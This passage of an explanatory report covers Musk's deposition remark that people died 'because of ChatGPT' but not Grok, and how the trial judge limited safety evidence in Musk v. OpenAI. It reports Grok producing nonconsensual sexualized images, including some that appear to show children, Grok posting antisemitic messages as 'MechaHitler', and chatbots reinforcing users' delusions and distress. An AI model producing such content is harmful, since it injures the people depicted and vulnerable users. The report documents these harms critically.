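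OpenAI came closest to comparing safety records in a letter of 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Halder's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Targets Elon Musk Over Alleged Anti-Competitive Moves* quotes Kwon's warning that Musk's attacks would hand the future of AI to competitors who "spurn any responsibility for safety". The letter also argued that a win for Musk would benefit Grok, which authorities around the world were investigating over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of women and children.

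Both officials already knew about Grok, since California's attorney general was running one of the investigations and Delaware's had joined a letter to xAI in January. Whatever its merits, Kwon's argument, like Altman's reply, was about one of Musk's companies and not about ChatGPT.

OpenAI also keeps a page about Musk, which PC Gamer covered during the trial. On it, OpenAI attributes his lawsuits to "jealousy, regret for walking away" and a wish to derail a competitor. The page doesn't mention suicide or the deposition.

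OpenAI probably had good reasons to say nothing about the remark. The families' lawyers could have quoted any answer against it, and a denial would have drawn more attention to the deaths just before jury selection. Individual deaths have remained an awkward subject for the company since then. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On'* (2026) describes a Vanity Fair interview in which a publicist interrupted questions to Altman about the suicide of Sophie Rottenberg, who had used ChatGPT. Altman discussed ChatGPT and mental health afterwards.

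### Whether the remark previewed Musk's trial strategy

Most articles about the remark appeared around 28 February 2026. They were mainly short news items with a few lines of comment, and some were rewrites of other outlets' reports.

Some writers thought the remark showed how Musk would argue his case. International Business Times UK suggested that he wanted to shift attention to safety and away from "the technicalities of corporate governance". This was partly right. By 30 April, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) had reported that he presented himself to the jury as a leading advocate for AI safety.

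But the remark is weak evidence of a plan. Musk made it five months before it became public, while answering questions about an open letter, and he could not have counted on anyone outside the case reading it. His demand for damages also did not depend on whether ChatGPT had been involved in a death. In January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026), his lawyers asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion, arguing that OpenAI had defrauded him by abandoning its nonprofit roots and partnering with Microsoft.

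### The charge of hypocrisy and the Grok images

The most common objection was that Musk was in no position to criticize OpenAI. The Hans India, Bizz Buzz and International Business Times UK reported the remark alongside safety controversies at xAI, mainly one over sexual images.

From late December 2025, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported his finding that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people presented as women.

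The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that there were about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (AI CERTs, *Musk OpenAI safety battle intensifies under global scrutiny*). That is around 190 images a minute, with one that appeared to show a child every 41 seconds. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at "at least" 23,000, but an estimate from a sample can also be too high.

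xAI's first public response was to warn users. On 3 January it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", in a post quoted by MEXC, and added that Grok made images only when users asked. His denial covered only naked images, so it was narrower than it sounds. Still, it resembles his testimony that "nobody" had killed themselves because of Grok. In both cases Musk put the number at zero when he had no good way of knowing it.

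The investigations followed quickly:

| Authority | What it did | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January | Published a further update in October |
| California's attorney general, Rob Bonta | Opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI to stop two days later | xAI announced restrictions, but Reuters found in February that they often failed |
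| A group of state and territorial attorneys general | Wrote to xAI in January with four demands | Delaware's, a member of the group, received OpenAI's letter about Musk in April |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in January | Still undecided on 3 December |

Ofcom (2026) is examining whether X met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. In February, Ofcom also set out the limits of how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. In the United States, Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026) reported Bonta's statement that creating child sexual abuse material is a crime. The D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* describes the joint letter, which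 asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

X announced safeguards in mid-January, and Ofcom welcomed them while continuing its investigation. But in early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users explicitly warned it that the subjects did not consent, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

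Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought that suit over sexualized images of her that users made with Grok. Grok's maker, formerly called xAI and now SpaceXSI, replied in October that sensible viewers would recognize the images it had left online as fictitious. It had removed others for breaching its terms. It also argued that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", much as Musk had argued in January. Asato answered that the company had rewritten users' requests to add graphic details. If that is true, the company did more than carry out users' requests. No court has decided the question.

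The timing makes Musk's remark harder to call hypocritical. He testified in September 2025, three months before the surge in images, so he wasn't ignoring an existing scandal. According to AI CERTs, Musk's supporters also pointed out that the images are a different kind of harm. Even millions of them wouldn't show that Grok had driven anyone to suicide.

Mishra (2026), in *Grok caused no suicide, OpenAI's ChatGPT did*, summarizes Musk as also making the broader claim that xAI gave safety a higher priority than OpenAI did. That claim looks weak even for the time he made it. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Her own study of X's three annual risk reports to the EU found that none assessed Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child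 abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

On 22 January, two days after Musk told people to keep their loved ones off ChatGPT, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It reviewed Grok's app, website and X account, and criticized its poor age checks and failing content moderation.

The critics had a strong case against Musk's general claim to put safety first, but a much weaker one against his comparison of suicides. OpenAI was slow to use either argument in court. Axios noted that nobody had mentioned Grok's explicit images in the first days of testimony, and suggested that OpenAI might be avoiding the subject because the law on chatbots' behavior is so unclear. OpenAI also had an interest in holding back, because blaming xAI for whatever Grok produces would make it harder to argue, in the families' suits, that OpenAI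 isn't to blame for what ChatGPT wrote.

### Whether anyone could verify the claim

AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates in AI, made the best version of a different criticism, pointing out that no court had ruled on OpenAI's liability and arguing that anecdotes can't settle which chatbot is safer. Its article proposed comparing companies on five measures: how often their models break company policy, how fast they take content down, how strictly they verify users, how openly they report incidents, and how often outsiders audit them.

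The criticism is right, but the proposed measures would not have tested Musk's claim. A company could do well on all five and still have a chatbot that responded badly in long conversations with suicidal people. Only incident reporting comes close to testing the claim, but companies seldom learn of users' deaths. Tests of how chatbots reply to people in crisis are more useful, and the few that included Grok did not show it to be safer than ChatGPT.

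### Whether the concern was fair anyway

Musk could have raised a real problem even if he was a hypocrite with a commercial motive, but few commentators argued this at length. AI CERTs reported critics' concern that a chatbot's tendency to agree with users can worsen their distress in long sessions, and The Hans India concluded that the dispute raised deeper questions about the accountability of AI companies.

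Altman's January reply supports this view better than anything in the press. Although he had good reason to dismiss a competitor's attack, he accepted that some ChatGPT users were in fragile states and that OpenAI had a responsibility to protect them. He challenged Musk's consistency and record but did not dispute that the subject was serious. A reader can share the concern without believing that ChatGPT caused the deaths or that Grok would have done better.

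This coverage includes no response to the remark from a bereaved family, a family's lawyer or an identifiable suicide-prevention expert. The families had some reason to stay out of it, because although Musk's attention publicized their cases, it also let OpenAI treat the subject as part of a feud between two billionaires. Prevention experts might also have objected to Musk's phrase "because of ChatGPT", since guidelines for reporting on suicide generally advise against attributing a death to a single cause.

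One article, BitcoinWorld's *Explosive* (2026), quotes three experts by name, including a supposed Stanford Law School professor who said the testimony turned a contractual dispute into a public safety concern. The article gets so many basic facts wrong that these quotations are not safe to use without confirmation from the people quoted.

### Errors in the retelling

BitcoinWorld dated the deposition to September 2024, a year too early, and its release to October 2024, 16 months too early. It moved other events to match, and had Musk referring to three lawsuits over ChatGPT from the summer of 2024, although the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI came in August 2025. This makes his remark look better founded than it was, because he could have pointed to several cases instead of one. The article also moved the scandal over Grok's images to September 2024, which would mean that Musk praised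 Grok's safety during it.

Other outlets described the deposition as courtroom testimony. The International Business Times UK headline said Musk was speaking "In Court", and the article claimed that he had "urged the court" to consider ChatGPT's safety outcomes. Beeble's *Musk Escalates OpenAI Legal Battle* (2026), credited to an "AI Agent", said the dispute had moved to "high-stakes courtroom testimony" and dated the deposition to February 2026. No jury had been selected yet. Readers could easily have assumed that a judge had allowed the comparison as evidence.

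AI CERTs gave the correct date for the deposition but wrote that the coming trial was about "trade-secret allegations". The trial was about Musk's donations and OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. The writer may have confused it with a separate trade-secrets suit that xAI had brought against OpenAI. The mistake matters because safety was at least somewhat relevant to the purpose of Musk's gifts, but would have been almost irrelevant to a dispute over stolen secrets.

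Mishra's news summary quoted the remark correctly, but its headline dropped "apparently" and presented Musk as declaring that ChatGPT did cause suicides. This smaller change may have misled more people, since anyone who read only the headline would have missed his one sign of doubt.

### The entry in the OECD's incident monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the remark in its incident monitor, a database that collects and categorizes news articles about harm from AI. The entry, *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes*, falls under "AI Incident", which covers harm that has happened, rather than "hazard", which covers harm that could happen.

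An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for the classification in the OECD database entry, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official views. The entry is evidence that the press covered the accusation and that the software classified the coverage as fitting its definition of an incident, but not that the OECD investigated any death.

The stated reasoning is also faulty. According to the entry, lawsuits and investigations confirm "that these harms have materialized", but a lawsuit confirms only that someone has alleged harm. The classification may still be correct, because the entry also covers sexual images that, according to direct evidence, Grok made. But the classification puts a documented harm and a disputed one under a single label, so nobody can cite it as confirmation that ChatGPT caused a suicide.

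## What the judge allowed the jury to hear about safety

Musk's deposition became public in the same week both sides asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep evidence from the jury. MLex's *Musk files motions in limine seeking to limit scope of California trial* (2026) reported Musk's requests on 25 February, and Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026) covered both sides' requests the next day. None of the motions she decided in March was about ChatGPT and suicide or the families' lawsuits, but her later rulings on Grok, an expert witness and the safety of particular products kept the subject from the jury.

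### Why the trial began in April

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued, but she offered Musk an early trial. Marc Toberoff, one of his lawyers, said they would accept "the Court's offer", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The court then scheduled the trial for March 2026, and some articles about the deposition still listed that month for the trial.

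The pretrial conference, a four-hour hearing, took place on 13 March. The trial date had already moved by then. Local News Matters gave the new date as 27 April in its report on the hearing, and Gonzalez Rogers "confirmed" it three days later in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Jury selection began on 27 April, and the lawyers gave their opening statements the next day.

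In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers banned sidebars, the whispered discussions lawyers hold with a judge while the jury waits, so jurors heard none of the arguments over safety evidence. Lawyers had to raise problems at 8:00, half an hour before testimony began, or after the jurors had gone home. They also had to warn their witnesses about her rulings, and she could strike the entire testimony of any witness who ignored one.

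### Grok, news articles and hearsay

Gonzalez Rogers decided ten motions in limine on 25 March, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Musk had filed five of them, OpenAI two and Microsoft three.

In one motion, Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI's business and competitive practices, its February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, and Grok, arguing that all of it was irrelevant and unduly prejudicial. Five months earlier, he had testified that nobody had killed themselves because of Grok. The motion didn't strictly contradict that testimony, since lawyers often try to exclude subjects their clients have discussed freely in depositions. But if the judge had granted it, Musk could hardly have repeated the comparison with ChatGPT to the jury.

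Musk mostly lost the dispute over evidence about xAI. Gonzalez Rogers called his involvement in the company "highly relevant" because his credibility and financial incentives were directly at issue, but she ruled out a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its articles of incorporation. Her reasons concerned xAI, which makes Grok, as a competitor of OpenAI. She did not say whether OpenAI could question Musk about Grok's behavior, such as the sexual images it had made of real people, and that issue came up again in the trial's first week.

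She also rejected Musk's grounds for excluding the 14 exhibits attached to his motion, some of which were deposition testimony. The order lists the exhibits only by number, so it doesn't show whether they included the remark about suicides.

Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on news articles created a different obstacle for the remark. Musk's lawyers wanted to use deposition testimony in which Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, answered questions about a *Wall Street Journal* article on Altman's removal. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the passages that quoted or responded to the article because it was hearsay, and said Musk could not bring it in through a "backdoor". But she allowed testimony about an *Economist* article on AI regulation because McCauley and Helen Toner, another former board member, had written it.

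She also excluded posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The executive was most likely Jan Leike, who wrote that day that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Musk said he wanted the posts only to show why he had not sued sooner. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk, by his own account, had hired lawyers to investigate in 2023, so posts from 2024 couldn't explain the delay.

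Musk had no first-hand knowledge of any death linked to ChatGPT either. He presumably knew about Adam Raine from the family's complaint or news reports. If he had told jurors that people had died because of ChatGPT, OpenAI could have objected on the same ground that kept out the *Journal* article. To prove the claim, he would have needed other witnesses, such as a parent and an expert who had studied the chats.

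### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He offered four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents "substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction".
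3. Despite the dangers, both companies and governments have strong reasons to try to build artificial general intelligence.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they "could become potentially catastrophic".

OpenAI moved to exclude all of this. At the March hearing, according to Local News Matters, its lawyer accepted Russell's credentials but argued that his opinions were personal views without enough science behind them. When Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably let Russell testify, the lawyer asked her to at least bar the subject of human extinction. The lawyer said that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3% a year over ten years, and that hearing this might make jurors worry about themselves and their families.

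Those percentages add up over time. If the yearly risk is p and stays constant, the risk over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is about 10% if p is 1% and about 26% if p is 3%. A juror who believed the higher figure might have found it hard to focus on the terms of a 2016 donation. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had only cited industry leaders' estimates, to support his view that there was some risk.

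In her written order, Gonzalez Rogers allowed Russell's first three opinions. OpenAI had objected that Russell said nothing about its own safety practices. She answered that his testimony could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also saw no unfair prejudice, because Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. She didn't elaborate, but jurors alarmed by Russell would presumably have had as much reason to distrust Musk as to distrust OpenAI.

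She excluded the fourth opinion for two reasons. First, an expert may not simply pass on other people's statements, and Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own. Second, she found under Rule 403 that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". Her reasons mostly concerned the probabilities, but she excluded the whole opinion, and the lawyers argued about that mismatch in the first week of the trial.

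The order ended with an exception. If one side opened the door to an excluded subject, the other could ask the judge to reconsider, as long as the jury was out of the room. Lawyers could also use excluded evidence to challenge a witness's credibility, after discussing it with her first.

### Whether Musk opened the door to xAI's safety record

Musk took the stand on 28 April. He told his own lawyer, Molo, that people could stop AI from "killing us all" only if nobody seeking a profit controlled it, Axios reported. The next day, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked him about xAI. Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and that xAI had the same risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

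Savitt also briefly approached the subject of Grok. In their live coverage for The Verge, Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported that he asked whether racist or sexist training material could have a bad effect on an AI system. He then mentioned a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that Musk and xAI had been fighting. Robertson thought Savitt was hinting that Musk's approach to safety at xAI undercut his credibility as a defender of AI safety.

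After the jury left on 29 April, the lawyers discussed whether Musk's testimony had opened the door to questions about xAI's safety record. OpenAI had a good argument that it had, because Musk had told jurors that profit makes AI dangerous, and it was fair to test that claim against his own for-profit AI company. But questions about Grok's record could have taken days and would have given Musk's lawyers a reason to bring up ChatGPT's.

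That afternoon, Lopatto reported that Savitt could ask a limited set of questions about for-profit and nonprofit motives, because Musk had raised the difference himself. Nobody would discuss the safety details of any specific product.

Lopatto regretted that the jury would now not hear about two subjects in particular. One was "MechaHitler", the name Grok gave itself in July 2025 while posting antisemitic messages on X. The other was Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for OpenAI's failure to flag the person who carried out a mass shooting there in February 2026. Lopatto's post doesn't attribute either example to a lawyer, so it doesn't show that anyone argued about the shooting in court. As in the Raine case, the complaint about Tumbler Ridge is that OpenAI failed to act on warning signs from a user.

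The report of the outcome comes from a short post by one reporter, Lopatto. The court began streaming audio of the trial only on 4 May, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), so the public record of the first week comes mainly from journalists in the room. The official transcript would show the exact terms. But Lopatto's account fits what several reporters heard Gonzalez Rogers say the next morning, when the lawyers were still arguing over how much they could ask about safety.

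### The argument over extinction on 30 April

Musk's side expected to call Russell on 30 April, and Molo had prepared a slide for his testimony that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. Before the jury came in, OpenAI objected that the slide violated the March order. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo argued that Gonzalez Rogers had barred only numerical estimates of the likelihood of extinction and that Russell could still refer to the risk; OpenAI renewed its objection, and she ruled that Russell could not discuss anything about a catastrophic or extinction event.

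Molo's reading had some basis in the March order, where the judge's reasons concerned borrowed probabilities. But the fourth opinion, as she quoted it, was that the risks could become catastrophic, with no number attached, and she granted OpenAI's motion to exclude all of it. If she had meant to bar only numbers, she would have had no reason to exclude that opinion.

Molo kept pressing the point, and NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes the exchange most fully. He called it "more than a little ironic" to keep jurors from understanding scientifically accepted risks when OpenAI presented itself as trying to prevent them. "We all could die because of AI," he said. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". She also found it ironic that Musk had a company in the same field despite those risks, and she suspected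 that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands.

"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge then said, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. She said it was also not a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, though she thought a federal court might hold one some day. NTD also reported that she acknowledged safety was an issue in the case, "but there are boundaries".

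The judge said "There are risks, sure", and Russell remained free to describe misuse, systemic effects and malfunction. Some coverage made her ruling sound broader than it was. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* (2026) said she had shut down claims that AI could pose a real-world threat. TechRadar agreed with her decision to keep the case on OpenAI's future direction.

The ruling probably hurt Musk's case less than Molo's protests suggest. Jurors had already heard Musk say that AI "could also kill everyone" while explaining why he had wanted a charity to develop it. His fear was relevant to the purpose of his gifts whether or not it was justified. Russell's testimony would have added an expert's opinion that the fear was justified, which the jury did not need to decide what the founders had agreed.

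Russell did not testify that day because Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury home early. The likely reason was another dispute about opening the door to evidence. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers, by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination, had let in potentially damaging evidence about his $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. This dispute did not concern xAI's safety record, but it arose within a day of the argument about that record.

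### What the rulings meant for the remark about suicide

Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Musk's remark in any of these rulings, but the 29 April limit covered both parts of it. Musk could not have claimed that people died because of ChatGPT, or that nobody died because of Grok, without discussing the safety of specific products.

For Musk's first two days on the stand, only the general rules of evidence and his own caution kept him from making the remark to the jury. He had good reason to be cautious, because the remark compared ChatGPT with Grok and would have given OpenAI a strong argument for showing jurors what Grok had done. Once the judge set the limit, it protected both companies by preventing OpenAI from raising Grok's sexual images and MechaHitler, and Musk from raising the deaths linked to ChatGPT.

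Jurors heard a safety allegation about one model, GPT-4 Turbo, so the limit cannot have been as absolute as it sounds in Lopatto's post. Later in the trial, Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

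The most likely explanation is that Gonzalez Rogers distinguished between how OpenAI's leaders behaved and what their products did to users. An allegation that Altman skipped a review and lied about it concerns how a charity was run, and jurors could assess it without knowing whether the model ever hurt anyone. To assess Musk's claim about the suicides, they would have had to decide what caused a death.

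### Whether the limits were fair

Musk had a serious argument for telling the jury about ChatGPT's harms. If AI's general risks were relevant to the case, actual injuries should have been too. Gonzalez Rogers had written in March that Russell's opinions on AI's potential risks were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Molo, in his opening statement, described OpenAI's mission as developing AI safely and openly.

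The deaths might have been better evidence than Russell's testimony. Russell could say only that companies have strong incentives to press ahead despite the risks. The families allege that OpenAI did so by releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. Proof of this would have connected the pursuit of profit to a particular decision and then to a death. Gonzalez Rogers could have told jurors to consider the deaths only as evidence of whether OpenAI had kept its commitment to safety. Because the jury was advisory, she could also have rejected a verdict that seemed to come from anger.

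But no one had proved the families' allegation, and Musk would have had to prove it in his own trial. The best evidence in the Raine case, the full chat transcripts, was under seal in another court. OpenAI would have responded with its own experts and with Adam's mental health history. The jury would then have heard intimate details about a dead teenager whose parents were not a party to the lawsuit, which was about Musk's donations to OpenAI.

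Time was also very short. Gonzalez Rogers gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each for their cases on liability, and Microsoft 8. The court sat from 8:30 to 1:40 with two 20-minute breaks, which left four and a half hours a day. Musk and OpenAI each had a little over five court days, including opening statements and closing arguments. A dispute over the cause of one death could have used up most of that time, and OpenAI could then have asked for equal time on Grok.

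Even then, evidence of the deaths would have helped Musk only on a secondary point, because his complaints about the Microsoft deal and the insiders' equity did not depend on whether ChatGPT was dangerous.

Gonzalez Rogers restricted OpenAI's evidence as well as Musk's. In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, she used the word "mini-trial" four times to explain why she was limiting or excluding evidence, and two of those rulings went against OpenAI. One barred its witnesses from telling jurors that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to its restructuring. The other excluded the findings of a law firm's investigation into Altman's 2023 dismissal.

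The judge's limit on discussing catastrophe is easier to criticize. A slide without a number did not have the flaw she had identified in March, and an expert of Russell's standing could have defended the general claim from his own work. The founders had also chosen a nonprofit partly because they feared catastrophe. The best argument for the limit is that OpenAI could win without disputing that fear. Its defense was that Musk's gifts had no specific conditions and that he sued too late, so frightening the jury would have prejudiced the case more than it helped resolve it.

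## What witnesses and lawyers said about safety at the trial

Jurors almost certainly never heard Musk's remark about ChatGPT and suicide. Reporters closely followed his testimony from 28 to 30 April, but neither KTVU's *Live updates*, a day-by-day log from the courthouse, nor the live coverage by Lopatto and Robertson mentions him repeating the remark or OpenAI's lawyers reading it aloud. Bloomberg Government, Axios and The Mendocino Voice didn't report it either. None of them reported another witness or a lawyer telling the jury that ChatGPT had contributed to a suicide.

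No reporter described a lawyer asking to use the remark or the judge ruling on it, so most likely neither side tried to use it. If one had, the judge's 29 April limit on discussing particular products would have kept it out.

Only the official transcript could prove that. Lawyers usually read deposition passages aloud or play a recording without making them exhibits, so a list of exhibits wouldn't be enough. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) collects early emails, photographs and corporate documents.

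Even without a transcript, the lack of press reports is strong evidence that jurors didn't hear the remark. It had made headlines two months earlier, and reporters covered much smaller things, including a sentence in the closing argument that the judge made Musk's lawyer correct. If anyone had told jurors that a defendant's product had led people to kill themselves, OpenAI would have objected at once, and the objection would probably have been the day's main story. KTVU's log skips 6, 7 and 11 May, but Musk had left the stand by then.

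### The parts of the deposition that jurors heard

Jurors did hear other passages from Musk's September 2025 deposition. On 29 April he struggled to give yes-or-no answers to OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, and KTVU reported that Savitt repeatedly read out what Musk had said under oath the year before.

In 2023 Musk posted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, but in his deposition he admitted that the figure was mistaken. On the stand, according to Lopatto and Robertson, he accepted $38 million but insisted that this was still a lot. He also told Savitt he wasn't sure what it meant to "attach" OpenAI to Tesla, though he had said in the deposition that he discussed merging the two.

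Savitt also used the deposition to question Musk about a four-page term sheet Altman had sent him in 2018 that summarized the planned for-profit arm. Musk testified that he hadn't read all of it. In the deposition he had said several times that he didn't think he had read it or looked at it closely. The Mendocino Voice reported that Savitt opened the next day's questioning by suggesting that the two accounts differed. The difference is small, but the term sheet mattered as evidence of when Musk knew about OpenAI's plans.

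Although none of these passages concerned safety, they may have affected how jurors judged Musk's testimony about it, because they made him look careless about facts he could easily have checked.

The remark was most likely to come up on 30 April, when Savitt asked Musk about the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The same subject had led Musk to mention the suicides in his deposition. According to live coverage by Lawler (2026) and other reporters for The Verge, Savitt asked why Musk hadn't disclosed that he was setting up xAI around the time he signed. Musk answered only that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures. The judge had set her limit the previous afternoon, and the reporters found Musk noticeably more subdued on the 30th. Savitt's narrower question about disclosure also gave Musk less room to talk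 about ChatGPT.

### Musk's account of OpenAI as a safeguard

Musk, the first witness, presented OpenAI as a response to Google co-founder Larry Page's indifference to human survival. Page had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors his own species over machines that might one day be conscious. Musk told jurors that he found Page's position "insane", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he compared a good AI outcome to *Star Trek* and a bad one to *The Terminator*.

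Musk wanted OpenAI to balance Google, which he said held "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He said he could have founded OpenAI as a company, like his others, but chose a nonprofit "for the public good". He argued that people building artificial general intelligence should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

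If jurors believed this, it explained why Musk gave the money but did not show that he gave it on particular terms, which he had to prove. Savitt asked him whether a lawyer had set conditions for the donations. Musk said no, but added that OpenAI had obviously started as a nonprofit and that its founding charter ruled out financial benefit to any person.

Savitt argued that Musk's concern about AI safety was recent or selective, not that AI was safe. Musk had testified that he warned President Obama about AI in 2015, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about that. He also asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation, which Musk couldn't recall offhand. The question about Obama was weak, because presidents hold many private conversations that nobody reports, but Savitt only had to make jurors wonder how much of the story depended on Musk's word. He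 didn't need to prove that Musk had invented the meeting.

Savitt's questions about OpenAI's own safety work were more effective. Musk said that because OpenAI sought a profit, it couldn't be safe. Savitt then asked whether he knew about its "safety card", and Musk smiled and asked why it would be a card. Axios explained that the term informally refers to a system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety test results. xAI publishes its own version, called a model card. When Savitt asked whether Musk had looked at what OpenAI publishes about safety, he replied, "I don't think it has credibility."

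Musk accused OpenAI of neglecting safety but gave jurors no sign that he had read its system cards, the company's own account of its safety work. A critic who had read them could have named a missing test or a warning that OpenAI ignored. Musk may have been right to distrust documents that a company writes about itself, and their unusual name may have confused him.

Musk also weakened his claim about profit when he conceded that a for-profit structure poses only "some safety risk," at xAI as well as OpenAI. If the risk is a matter of degree, it depends on what each company does, and Musk could tell jurors little about what OpenAI did.

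Musk's better answer was that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only turning a charity into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". This is consistent with owning xAI, but it is an argument about keeping a promise, and OpenAI's safety record doesn't make it stronger or weaker.

On 30 April Savitt got Musk to confirm that all his companies were for-profit, that he considered them socially beneficial, and that xAI had not released the code of its most advanced Grok models. Musk said xAI would release it. Savitt then asked why, if a nonprofit mattered so much, Musk had never formed one to develop artificial general intelligence. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk said, and asked why he would create another. The Mendocino Voice called this his best moment in the cross-examination. Musk's reply answered the question about 2015 well but didn't explain why he set up his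 next AI company differently.

*Closing time* (Lopatto, 2026) notes that Musk also admitted that xAI had distilled other companies' models, including OpenAI's, meaning it had trained a model on their outputs. The admission was embarrassing mainly for commercial reasons, but it also complicates his comparison of the two chatbots, because Grok learned partly from models made by the company whose product he called dangerous.

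Musk told jurors about the risk of human extinction once more before he left the stand. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to clarify an earlier phrase about a "robot army", and Musk answered that robots had to be safe so as not to cause "a Terminator situation". Lawler and colleagues reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers then asked him to sum up the film's plot in a sentence, and that he said that in the worst case AI kills everyone. KTVU attributed the question to Musk's lawyer and reported that the judge warned Musk not to make such statements again. Earlier that morning, she had barred his expert witness from discussing extinction.

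### Stuart Russell and "delusional reinforcement"

Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, took the stand on 4 May. Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour and had planned 30 minutes for its own questions. The Verge's live post *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026) reports that he started with risks to individuals. He said AI systems discriminate more often than people expect and can reinforce "delusional beliefs", such as a belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien. According to the AP report carried by SecurityWeek, he also described emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis.

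This was the closest the reported testimony came to the harms alleged in the families' lawsuits. Several plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025 say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. But Russell was talking about AI in general. The Verge's reporter noted that little of what he had said by then related to OpenAI, and he doesn't mention suicide in either account. A juror who had read about the lawsuits could have connected them to his testimony, but nobody gave the jury evidence for that connection.

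*The billionaires' duel at the courthouse* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) opens with Lance Jackson's sketch of the full courtroom, with a witness in the box beside the judge. Jackson wrote "Delusional reinforcement" on the sketch, among other words, and may have copied the phrase from a slide. The caption doesn't name the witness, but it was very probably Russell, since his reported testimony closely matches the phrase.

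The jurors were almost certainly present when Russell talked about delusions. The arguments over what he could say had taken place without the jury, before he took the stand. He was now answering questions from Musk's lawyer in the ordinary way, with OpenAI's lawyers objecting. When he turned to job losses, one of OpenAI's lawyers objected that he was speculating, and the judge told Musk's lawyer to move on. Musk's lawyer asked about jobs again, and the judge sustained another objection. She also struck a comment about Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, as outside the scope of his testimony.

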